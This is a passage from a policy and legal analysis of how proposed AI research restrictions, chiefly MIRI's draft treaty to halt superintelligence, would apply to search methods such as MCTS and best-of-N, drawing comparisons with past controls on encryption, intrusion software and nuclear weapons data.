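AlphaProof runs the same tree search during training and on new problems, but in training a second program uses successful proofs to update the network. Xu and colleagues' system is also used in both settings, and mainly the source of the score changes. Known answers identify the successful solutions in training, while the model writes its own verifier for new mathematics and programming problems. Novikov and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve's pool of scored programs could likewise help train the next Gemini model.

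A rule that restricted training but exempted inference would therefore not affect the search in Project E until the laboratory trained on its results. To enforce the rule, an inspector would have to trace where the training data came from, which is hard because a correct Lean proof looks the same whether a person or a search found it. Much of this data is also public. Mathlib, which mathematicians maintain for their own use, supplied AlphaProof's first examples, and anyone could train a model on Alpöge's 17 million lines. Anyone drafting a ban on training with search results would have to decide whether it covers published mathematics.

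Training on variants makes the boundary between training and inference even less clear. Hubert and colleagues count it as a way of using more compute at inference, but it changes the network's weights, so under the usual definition it is training. A restriction could exempt weight changes that a developer discards after solving the problem. However, the developer would still have the proof and could use it in the next full training run.

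A limit on scale might cover some of this work. The chips that Hubert and colleagues used would perform about 4 × 10²² operations in 500 TPU-days at full speed, so work on a single olympiad problem could exceed a 10²² FLOP limit on experiments. A training-compute threshold might miss searches that produce training data, such as those in rStar-Math.

OpenAI was still training its model while the agents worked on Navier–Stokes, and it moved them to a newer version partway through. OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether it used any of the agents' results in training. An inspector would need access to the training data to find out.

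### When a faster algorithm is also AI research

Since 1969, mathematicians have studied how many multiplications a matrix product needs. Matrix multiplication is also the main operation in training a language model, so a better general method would advance both fields. A rule that restricts research by its subject would probably allow the search for a 48-multiplication method, because it is research on matrices. The search could still be unlawful under a rule that restricts research by its effect, if the method made training faster. Engineers may have to test the method on real chips to find out whether it does.

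Small effects are also hard to regulate. A 1% cut in training time is well below any threshold a regulator is likely to set, but 69 successive cuts of that size would halve the training time.

Two kinds of speedup would have different effects under a cap on training compute. Google's new tiling performs the same operations in less time, so a developer at the cap would finish sooner but could do no more training. A method that needs fewer operations, if it worked in practice, would weaken the cap by letting the developer do more training under it. This second kind of speedup is closer to pure mathematics.

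AlphaEvolve requires the user to write the goal as a program, which gives an inspector something unusual to examine. For the tiling work, `evaluate` measured speed on the matrix sizes that Google's engineers used, so its purpose was easy to see. A license that defined projects by purpose could cover that one. For the 48-multiplication method, `evaluate` counted multiplications. An AI company and a university mathematician could submit identical files, so an inspector could not tell their purposes apart from the files alone.

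A regulator could instead allow the discovery and restrict its use, for example by forbidding Google from using the new tiling to train Gemini. This is feasible for code written for one purpose but much harder for the scheduling rule, which frees capacity for every job in Google's data centers, including AI training.

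## The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed proposal to limit AI research by treaty. It would restrict discoveries themselves as well as their use. It is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Governments would cap training runs, register AI chips and restrict research that could make those controls ineffective. Scher and colleagues write in their announcement that the halt could last for decades.

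MIRI has published two versions of the draft, which describe the restricted research differently. The older version excludes search over a finished model's outputs, though this is clear only from a definition elsewhere in the text, and the restriction seems at first to cover it. The newer version omits search from its main clause but includes it in the notes.

### Two versions

The older version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters write that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. The treaty would set up an international agency under a council of 15 countries. The newer version is the paper by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI announced on November 18, 2025. It replaces the agency with a smaller technical body under a council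 that at first has only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

Both versions prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance. Both also require owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

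The two versions differ most in Article VIII, which lists the restricted research. The table compares *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website with the November text.

| | Website treaty, September 2025 | Agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | "methods used to create frontier models" | "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" |
| Effect required | Better capabilities, or more efficient "AI development, deployment, or use" | "significantly" better capabilities, or "dramatically" less computation |
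| Other kinds of AI | All research into "paradigms beyond machine learning" | Only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
| Work on one application | No exemption | Exempt if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities" |
| Status of the list | Complete | Examples only |

Both lists also include the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and methods for spreading a training run over many sites.

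MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 quotes the November clause on training methods unchanged and keeps the same thresholds. It leaves out the notes, where Scher and colleagues explain how broadly they think the restriction should apply.

### Why the drafters would restrict research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for doing it anyway. The main one is that algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. If 16 H100s are safe today, the limit would have to fall to about five after one year, less than one after three, and a fifth of one after four. Most consumer computers have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, according to MIRI's summary.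 By the fourth year, inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

The rate may be higher. In a December 2025 analysis, MIRI suggested that "catch-up" progress might cut the computation needed to match an existing model 60-fold a year. At that rate, the safe limit would fall from 16 chips to about a quarter of a chip in the first year.

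They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A steady threefold improvement would give governments time to see the agreement weakening, but a jump might not. The remaining reason is that a different approach to AI might need far less computation than deep learning, and limits on chips would then do little.

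Limits on computation alone would not stop this research. Scher cites a study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by Barnett (2025), which suggests that even strict caps, such as the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study covers only pretraining innovations, so it doesn't measure how much computation research on search needs. Some of that research, such as the labeling for *Math-Shepherd*, needs very little.

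### How each version treats search

In the website treaty, the clause with the words "deployment, or use" doesn't cover best-of-N sampling or MCTS, although those words seem to describe search. The clause applies only to improvements in "methods used to create frontier models". *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It website defines that term to include data generation, reinforcement learning and other training methods, and to exclude methods "that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Best-of-N sampling and MCTS don't change a model's parameters, which are its weights. The clause would cover, for example, a new way of training a model so that it needs less computation to run.

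This definition treats methods with similar effects differently. Improving the reinforcement learning that led DeepSeek-R1 to backtrack in its own text would be restricted research, but improving a tree search over the same model's outputs would not, even if some of the gain were the same.

The November agreement keeps the definition, including the exclusion, but its Article VIII no longer uses the defined term and refers instead to methods for "training". Running MCTS on a finished model isn't training in ordinary usage. It also isn't training under the agreement's definition of a training run, which is a process that optimizes an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", because MCTS on a finished model searches for better answers without changing the parameters.

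The notes to Article VIII are much broader. Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover all research that might increase AI systems' capabilities, which currently includes advances in algorithms for "pre-training, post-training, and inference". In their rationale, they count innovations that make "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" among the sudden jumps they fear.

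Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government or court would start from the article's ordinary meaning and use the drafting history mainly to confirm that meaning or resolve an ambiguity. The November text is ambiguous. Its opening sentence covers any research that would "materially advance toward ASI", and its clause on training gives one example. A regulator could use the opening sentence, supported by the notes, to restrict a new search method. A researcher could answer that the drafters wrote "training" and that the notes are not part of the agreement. The experiments by Snell and colleagues, which used search to make up for a smaller model, would be lawful on the researcher's reading but might not be on the regulator's.

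The article and its rationale also differ on how large an effect research must have to be restricted. The November clause covers only research that would "dramatically" reduce the computation needed or "significantly" increase capabilities, and it defines neither word. But the drafters' main reason for restricting research is steady progress, which can come from many small improvements like AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The website treaty sets no minimum effect, so it could cover each of these improvements. In the November version, only the notes are broad enough to include them.

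The website treaty is much stricter than the other version on older kinds of AI. Both define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning" or action, which could describe a route planner or a train scheduler. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition is "possibly too broad". The website treaty restricts all research into paradigms beyond machine learning, so a literal reading could cover new work on A* or branch and bound. The article's stated purpose, to prevent research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, could support a narrower reading. A footnote names AlphaGo, a tree-search program, as a system that doesn't fit neatly into pre-training, post-training and inference.

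The November notes list older approaches, including fast genetic algorithms and "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI"), only as possible later additions if they come to seem likely to lead to ASI. GOFAI is the symbolic tradition to which Newell and Simon's generate-and-test belongs.

Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". They write that governments would need such controls once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI development, simply by running. As of August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for that. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect.

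They also describe the growth of inference compute since OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this growth could undermine rules based on training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) considered whether it could undermine MIRI's thresholds.

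### Who decides what is restricted

Both versions divide restricted research into two classes. Researchers may continue controlled research, but their government must monitor it and open it to international review. Nobody may do prohibited research, which the website treaty calls "banned". The articles contain no test for deciding which class a project belongs to.

A Research Controls division with a representative from each member country makes that decision. The division interprets the categories, answers researchers' questions and can propose changes to the definition of restricted research. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can move the boundary immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change after that requires a majority vote of the council under the website treaty, or agreement between the United States and China under the November version.

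Under this arrangement, the division could settle the doubt about search by exempting search over finished models, placing it in the controlled class, or prohibiting it after an unexpectedly strong result. It could also correct a mistake quickly, for instance by announcing that the restriction doesn't apply to planning algorithms. The drawback is that a lawful three-year research project could become a crime in its second year.

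A member country may not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research either. The examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues say they made the list long so that countries couldn't escape responsibility by splitting up a project. A company in one country might hire an employee in another who operates chips in a third, and each country would be responsible for stopping its own part. Their precedents include the American "born secret" doctrine for nuclear weapons information and past controls on encryption.

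The ban on teaching would be hard to apply to search. If the division prohibited research on MCTS for language models, a lecture on the UCT formula would still be the same whether the students planned to work on board games, chemistry or language models. The article also doesn't specify whether "sharing" includes teaching results that were public before the division prohibited further work on them.

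### Checking compliance

Article IX requires each country to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in areas close to restricted research, tells them where the boundary is, and punishes violations. The agency must also provide a secure way to report accidental restricted discoveries. International inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place permanent auditors in high-risk organizations. The version of Article IX on the If Anyone Builds It website would also let inspectors track researchers' whereabouts. Notes to both versions suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity.

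The drafters think this is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The small numbers apply better to training frontier models than to search, because best-of-N takes a few lines of code and *PRISM* got large gains from prompts and a downloaded model. The areas "adjacent" to search research would also include operations research, classical planning and automated theorem proving, whose researchers may never have worked on a language model.

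The November version adds a list of approved techniques. Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site have to approve the run in writing. This avoids one problem with banning methods by name, because a laboratory gains nothing by switching from MCTS to beam search if neither is on the list. But the list applies only to training runs, so it would cover a search whose results go into a large training run but not a search that a company runs for its customers.

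The controls on chips have the same gap. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training by 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference. That would block a large training run but hardly affect best-of-N, because the samples are independent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether a developer could evade the agreement by spreading a training run over many small clusters, but best-of-N can be spread over many sites without any special method.

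Even the limit on unmonitored chips allows substantial experiments. Anyone could own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and on that many chips the first round of rStar-Math, which originally took two weeks, would take roughly ten.

Scher's later paper catalogs 28 ways to verify a research ban. It favors intelligence agencies and whistleblowers for finding secret projects, and automated methods for known AI companies. Whistleblowers might receive a share of the fines, as they do under an American program for reporting securities fraud. An AI system could review a company's code and report only findings such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm", which would protect trade secrets. Companies might also have to register research plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them.

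Another option is to run classifiers over all of a model's prompts and responses. This could reveal that the model is helping to design a training algorithm. An experiment on search would be harder to recognize, because its prompts might be ordinary mathematics problems sent hundreds of times, much like the traffic from a commercial service that samples in parallel. Scher acknowledges that users could disguise their work and that, because inference needs few chips, inspectors would have to monitor nearly all relevant clusters to be confident.

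Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains in capability. Search makes these tests harder to interpret, because a better search program can raise a model's score without changing its weights. Inspectors would have to hold the number of samples and the verifier constant, or treat every improvement in search as a possible violation. Scher regards test results as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

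These methods can have an effect without working perfectly. Scher informally estimates that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. Scher calls this estimate speculative, and it covers frontier AI research as a whole. Work on search might fall less, because researchers in other fields would have lawful reasons to continue it.

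### Objections and replies

Countries might cheat, but MIRI argues that a large secret project would be difficult to run, partly because few people have the necessary knowledge. The notes to Article IX express less confidence about small projects. Scher and colleagues admit there that work on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Much research on search could also be done by a few people on ordinary hardware.

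Some countries might also refuse to join. The drafters expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all of them, partly by offering access to AI chips. The coalition would deny chips to the rest, and could use sanctions or, as a last resort, cyberattacks and military force to stop a project aimed at ASI.

Critics also fear that governments would use the agreement to increase their power over citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers and the monitoring of computers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in existence. This argument for preventing superintelligence carries less weight for a researcher whose work is far from superintelligence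 but close to the boundary of the restriction.

The most important objection for search is that the restriction would damage other research. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if the restriction has to be "somewhat broad within AI". This depends on being able to tell which research counts as AI. That is usually possible for training methods, but an improvement to MCTS is a contribution both to AI and to other fields.

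In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher had already acknowledged that benign AI activities are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. The 2026 paper adds that well-meaning governments could implement the restrictions badly and harm research they meant to allow. It leaves open which research to restrict, so the gap between Article VIII and its notes remains. IFP, an American think tank, gives broad bans as an example of the poorly reasoned policy that a public backlash against AI might produce, though it doesn't single out MIRI's draft.

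### The five test projects

| Project | Website treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A: theorem about tree search | Restricted if read literally: "paradigms beyond machine learning" | Probably allowed: unlikely to "materially advance toward ASI" |
| B: planner for chemists | Restricted in part if read literally: "paradigms beyond machine learning" | Allowed: "scientific discovery" |
| C: search library | Mostly allowed: "do not change the parameters" | Unclear: not "training", but the notes include "inference" |
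| D: process reward model | Restricted if it improves "training algorithms" | Unclear: may not "significantly increase model capabilities" |
| E: training on search results | Restricted if the method is new: "data generation" | Restricted if the method is new and the gain large: "methods for training" |

The theorem in **Project A** concerns an algorithm that doesn't learn. On a literal reading, the website treaty restricts such work whatever its application. The November version probably allows it, but not under the exemption for specific applications, because a theorem about trees in general has no specific application. The researcher would have to argue that a tighter bound doesn't bring ASI materially closer, and that argument would get weaker if laboratories began to use the bound to speed up search over language models.

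Project B is safest under the November text, whose exemption names scientific discovery and, in a later paragraph, drug discovery and materials science. The exemption applies only while the work doesn't advance general capabilities. If the chemists' team found a better selection rule for MCTS and published it, other people could use the rule with a language model, so the paper might be unlawful even though the planner would still be lawful.

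**Project C** uses known algorithms, and both versions restrict research or improvements, so packaging an old method might not be restricted. If the programmers add a new search algorithm, the website treaty's exclusion protects its use with language models, though the clause on other paradigms could still apply to the algorithm itself. Under the November version, a program written only for school timetables could claim the exemption for specific applications, but the library could not, because it also works with a frontier model.

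**Project D** fine-tunes an open model into a scorer. Under the website treaty, its status depends on whether the research group has improved a method for creating frontier models. Using the scorer only to guide a search doesn't improve such a method, but using it to supply rewards for reinforcement learning might, and the group can't control how people use the weights once they are public. Under the November version, it also matters whether the gain is significant. The training run itself would probably need no approval, because fine-tuning a small model on a few hundred thousand solutions takes far less than 10²² FLOP.

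**Project E** is the clearest target of both versions, and Article IV would usually be enough to stop it, because a frontier laboratory's next model would normally take far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the laboratory trained a smaller model, using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the November version would require every technique in the run to be on the approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, only Article VIII would apply, and a laboratory that repeated a published recipe could argue that it had improved nothing. Under either version, the laboratory could keep running its existing search on the current model and selling the answers.

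## Encryption, intrusion software and nuclear simulation codes

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict one use of techniques that have many other uses. Governments have tried similar restrictions on encryption, software for breaking into computers, and the physics of nuclear weapons. Each rule also applied to people whose work had little to do with its aim. Officials spent years rewriting the rules on encryption and intrusion software, and they gave up trying to enforce the nuclear rule against a magazine.

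### Encryption by function and key length

For decades American law treated encryption software as a munition, because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide messages that American agencies wanted to read. In 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them today. Because the controls apply to exports, Americans have remained free to use strong encryption at home.

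According to BIS's *Crypto for data confidentiality*, the main entry covers products that use cryptography to keep data secret. It excludes products that use cryptography only to check a user's identity, sign documents, detect tampering or prevent copying. It also excludes encryption for games, broadcasts and medical records.

These exclusions depend on what a product does with the mathematics, because the mathematics itself can be identical. In RSA, a widely used system, anyone may know the numbers n and e, but only the owner knows a third number, d. If m is a message written as a number, then

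encrypting: c = m^e mod n, and decrypting: m = c^d mod n

signing: s = m^d mod n, and checking: m = s^e mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 encrypts to 31, because 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. Raising 31 to the seventh power gives back 4. Signing the same message gives 16, and anyone can check the signature by cubing 16, which again gives 4. Real systems use much larger numbers and prepare the message first, but one short function can still do all four jobs. A product that uses it only for signatures is outside the entry, however long its key.

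BIS's *Key Length* sets limits for products that keep data secret of 56 bits when both sides share one key, 512 bits for the RSA modulus, and 112 bits for systems based on elliptic curves. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁶) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. An inspector can estimate how hard a product is to break from the key length in its design.

Of the five ways to word a rule, this one combines purpose with scale. A drafter could copy the purpose part by requiring a license for search software that improves general-purpose language models but not for software that plans timetables. The numerical threshold is harder to copy. The number of samples in best-of-N, the obvious candidate, is a poor guide to capability because the gain from extra samples depends so much on the task.

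BIS's 2013 list also narrowed the rule by excluding many products that contained cryptography but had some other primary function. A similar exclusion would exempt the chemists' planner in Project B, whose function is to plan syntheses, but not the library in Project C, which only does search.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the line between encryption and other mathematics was absurd, and wrote a program to show why. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can use to work out the input. Programmers use these functions to detect errors and make digital signatures. But a hash function can also turn a secret key into a stream of numbers that nobody can predict without the key. Adding those numbers to a message hides it, and subtracting them recovers it.

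Bernstein's program, Snuffle, built an encryption system around a hash function in fewer than four printed pages. It did not include the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user supplied one. Project C's library is incomplete in the same way because it has no model or scorer.

The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license to publish the program, a paper about the method, or instructions in English. It later withdrew its claim over the paper. When the Commerce Department took over, it exempted source code on paper but not the same code on a floppy disk or a website. It also denied encryption software the exceptions for published and fundamental research that other software had.

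Bernstein sued, and two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for him in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as "mathematicians use equations or economists use graphs". The government argued that it was controlling what the code does, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that otherwise protected expression does not lose its protection because it has some function.

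The rules were unconstitutional because of how the government licensed publication. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. No deadline applied once they referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal. There was evidence that cryptographers had begun to censor themselves to avoid trouble with later applications.

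Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, regarded source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine and thought most people who obtain it want to use it rather than read it. The majority did not dispute that code can be a tool, and stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and gave no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs.

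The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back in April 2000.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about code but did not strike down the licensing rules. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic copy would need a license if it contained controlled software. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

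The Sixth Circuit still gave weight to what code does. A government can restrict code for a substantial reason, such as national security, if it shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce that harm. The judges left the lower court to consider Junger's claims under the amended rules.

The amendments partly took account of open-source software development, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2000). Under BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available encryption source code is now outside the export regulations. Anyone who publishes code with "non-standard cryptography" must first email the government the web address or a copy. The regulation still describes its target as the "functional capacity to encrypt information", not any "informational or theoretical value" in the software. Exporters can send most other encryption products abroad under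 a standing exception.

An American restriction on search would face Bernstein's objections if it required a license to publish the proof in Project A or the library in Project C. Officials would probably need specific criteria, deadlines and court review. The phrase "materially advance toward ASI" in the MIRI agreement is about as open-ended as the standard the Ninth Circuit rejected.

Project D's protection is less certain. People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody reads the billions of numbers in a scorer's weights, so a court might treat them more like object code. In Project E, the laboratory publishes nothing. It runs a search and trains a model on its own computers, so neither ruling offers it much protection.

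Exempting published code, which worked for encryption, would also be a poor fit for a research restriction. With encryption, the government could stop controlling published code and still control finished products and unpublished technology. A restriction meant to stop the discovery of better search methods can't exempt publication, because that is how a method reaches other laboratories.

### Intrusion software

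The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each state applies the lists through its own export law. In 2013 the members added tools related to "intrusion software". Security researchers understood the aim to be protecting activists and dissidents from surveillance by their governments.

BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the first American proposal for applying the entry, sets out the definition. Intrusion software has to meet two conditions:

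1. Its developers designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures.
2. It extracts or changes data, or it changes a program's "standard execution path" so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The definition of intrusion software excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and a few other products. The members controlled the tools for generating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

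Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, argued that the definition confuses a technique with "just one of its potential uses". Changing how another program runs is routine in software engineering. Microsoft's Detours library does this to let companies monitor, debug and patch their software. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. A short list of excluded products could not cover every defensive tool that works this way.

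They also thought the two-layer structure made things worse. To find flaws, defenders use programs that generate attacks automatically, and they share both the programs and the attacks they find. The entry controlled the tools that researchers use to study thousands of malicious samples, even though it did not control the individual samples.

The definition of intrusion software implicitly depended on intent, although its drafters had hoped to describe a technical capability without judging anyone's intentions. Bratus (2015) explained why in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*. A program has a "standard" path only because its developers meant it to run in a certain way, and in general nobody can recover that intention from the code. A security patch also makes a program follow instructions from outside, and a defender may have to bypass a protective measure to install one.

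### The 2015 proposal and its repair

BIS proposed to require a license for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. By default, it would refuse licenses for tools that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. It expected the rule to cover proprietary research on vulnerabilities and commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses.

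Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, warned that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses. Its engineers work in many countries, so the rule could cover their emails, code reviews and even some conversations about a flaw. Martin and Willis wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the company that can fix it.

The digital-rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that the British version of the entry did not affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing, while the American proposal could be read to include both. Fuzzing is a form of generate-and-test. One program feeds another many unusual inputs and records which ones crash it, so the crash serves as the verifier.

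BIS received almost 300 comments. It decided against amending its proposal and went back to the Wassenaar members to renegotiate the entry itself. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists the changes that the members published in December 2017:

| | 2013 entry | After the 2017 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | For the generation, operation or delivery of intrusion software, or communication with it | For its generation, "command and control", or delivery |
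| Technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack | No specific exemption | Exempt |
| Products that only deliver software updates | No specific exemption | Exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorizes the update |

The 2021 American rule added an exception that lets exporters send the tools to most countries without applying for a license. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, many foreign government customers, or most private customers in certain countries. Exporters also can't use the exception when they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's or operator's permission.

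BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 more license applications a year from all exporters together, about 50 of them under the new entries. BIS based its estimate on rough averages, and Google's figure was a critic's warning, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the new wording clearly covers far fewer transactions than the old wording could have.

Some of the narrowing also lets dangerous tools through. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber Activities* notes that the American controls do not cover intrusion software itself, even when it can generate or deliver other intrusion software. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement list penetration-testing software as controlled but open-source versions as not controlled. A buyer who can't get a license for a commercial tool may therefore find a free one that does much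 the same thing.

Governments have since begun to address the trade in these tools more directly. According to SIPRI (2026), 27 states have endorsed a code of practice from the Pall Mall Process, an initiative on the spread and irresponsible use of commercial intrusion tools.

A restriction on software that "generates, scores and selects candidate outputs" would repeat the error of 2013, since it would cover timetabling programs and fuzzers. Exempting products one at a time would miss any the drafter had not thought of. Bratus and colleagues instead proposed defining the controlled software by the harm it did, which was secretly sending a person's data elsewhere without informed permission. The nearest equivalent for search would be a rule against using it to produce a more capable general-purpose model, which would cover Project E but not Projects A and B.

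Breaking into a computer wrongs its owner, so an exporter of intrusion software can often check whether the owner agreed. In Project E, the laboratory owns the model and has authorized the work. The feared harm would be to other people, from a model that doesn't exist yet. An inspector therefore has to predict how capable the next model will be, because checking for permission wouldn't reveal that harm.

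### A published method and secret data

Monte Carlo tree search is named after the Monte Carlo method, which came out of nuclear weapons research. The method uses many random trials to estimate a result that is too hard to calculate exactly. Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, described it openly in a statistics journal in 1949.

To simulate neutrons in a block of material, for example, a program first draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes how far one neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

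distance = −λ × ln u

Here λ is the average distance for that material. If λ is 3 cm and u is 0.5, the neutron travels about 2.1 cm. The program then selects at random, using measured probabilities, whether the nucleus absorbs the neutron, deflects it, or splits and releases more neutrons. It follows each new neutron in the same way. After many thousands of these histories, the averages indicate whether a chain reaction would grow or die out. Medical physicists use the same method to plan radiation treatment.

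A simulation code models a particular weapon only when someone enters data about that weapon, such as its dimensions and materials. American law controls those data through the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material for energy, unless the government has declassified them.

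The rule on Restricted Data is worded by object and covers even ideas. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data are "born secret", which means that the law covers them from the moment anyone thinks of them, including a private citizen who has never seen a classified document.

The government tested the doctrine in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the account together from unclassified sources and interviews. He described a design that Ulam, who coauthored the openly published Monte Carlo paper, had worked out with Edward Teller in 1951. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge barred publication. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government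 dropped the case. The magazine published the article, and no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

The Ninth Circuit cited the case in *Bernstein* as part of a very narrow exception for national security. To stop a publication in advance on that ground, the government must prove that the publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government did not claim that Bernstein's code met this test. It would also be hard to show that a paper on tree search meets it, because MIRI's main argument concerns many small improvements that add up over years.

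A "born secret" rule for search would also have much less to protect. Hydrogen bomb design data have few uses outside weapons, and the government kept them secret from the start. A search loop contains no secret, and the rules for choosing a branch have been public for decades, so the doctrine could apply only to future improvements. It might also classify work unrelated to language models, such as a better rule for choosing branches that a railway planner devised for scheduling trains.

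The weights are the closest thing to weapon data in a language model system, since they turn a public method into a particular capability. A government could leave the search loop unrestricted and require laboratories to keep the weights of frontier models and the best scorers secret. That would prevent the release planned in Project D, but it would not affect models whose weights people have already downloaded, which are enough to run best-of-N with an ordinary test suite.

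## The 2018 US list of AI technologies

American export controls on encryption and intrusion software each covered one kind of product. In 2018 the Commerce Department considered controlling AI as a whole, starting with a list broad enough to cover chess programs and train timetables. It never adopted the AI part of that list as written. Over the next eight years it controlled one narrow kind of mapping software, issued but never enforced a control on the weights of very large models, and then restricted two models by name for 18 days.

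### Eleven branches of AI

The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 requires the Commerce Department to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, but leaves officials to identify them. BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), published that November, asked the public how to identify the emerging ones and gave 14 categories as examples, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. According to Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018), these categories largely matched the technologies in a Defense Department report on China from the same year.

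The AI category has 11 items, and at least six of them cover methods of search:

| Item | Examples in the notice | Search methods it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | "scheduling, game playing" | A*, branch and bound, MCTS |
| Evolution and genetic computation | "genetic algorithms, genetic programming" | AlphaEvolve's loop |
| Reinforcement learning | None | AlphaZero's cycle of search and training |
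| Expert systems | "decision support systems, teaching systems" | Search through hand-written rules |
| Speech and audio processing | "speech recognition and production" | Beam search, as in Harpy |
| Natural language processing | "machine translation" | Any search over a language model's outputs |

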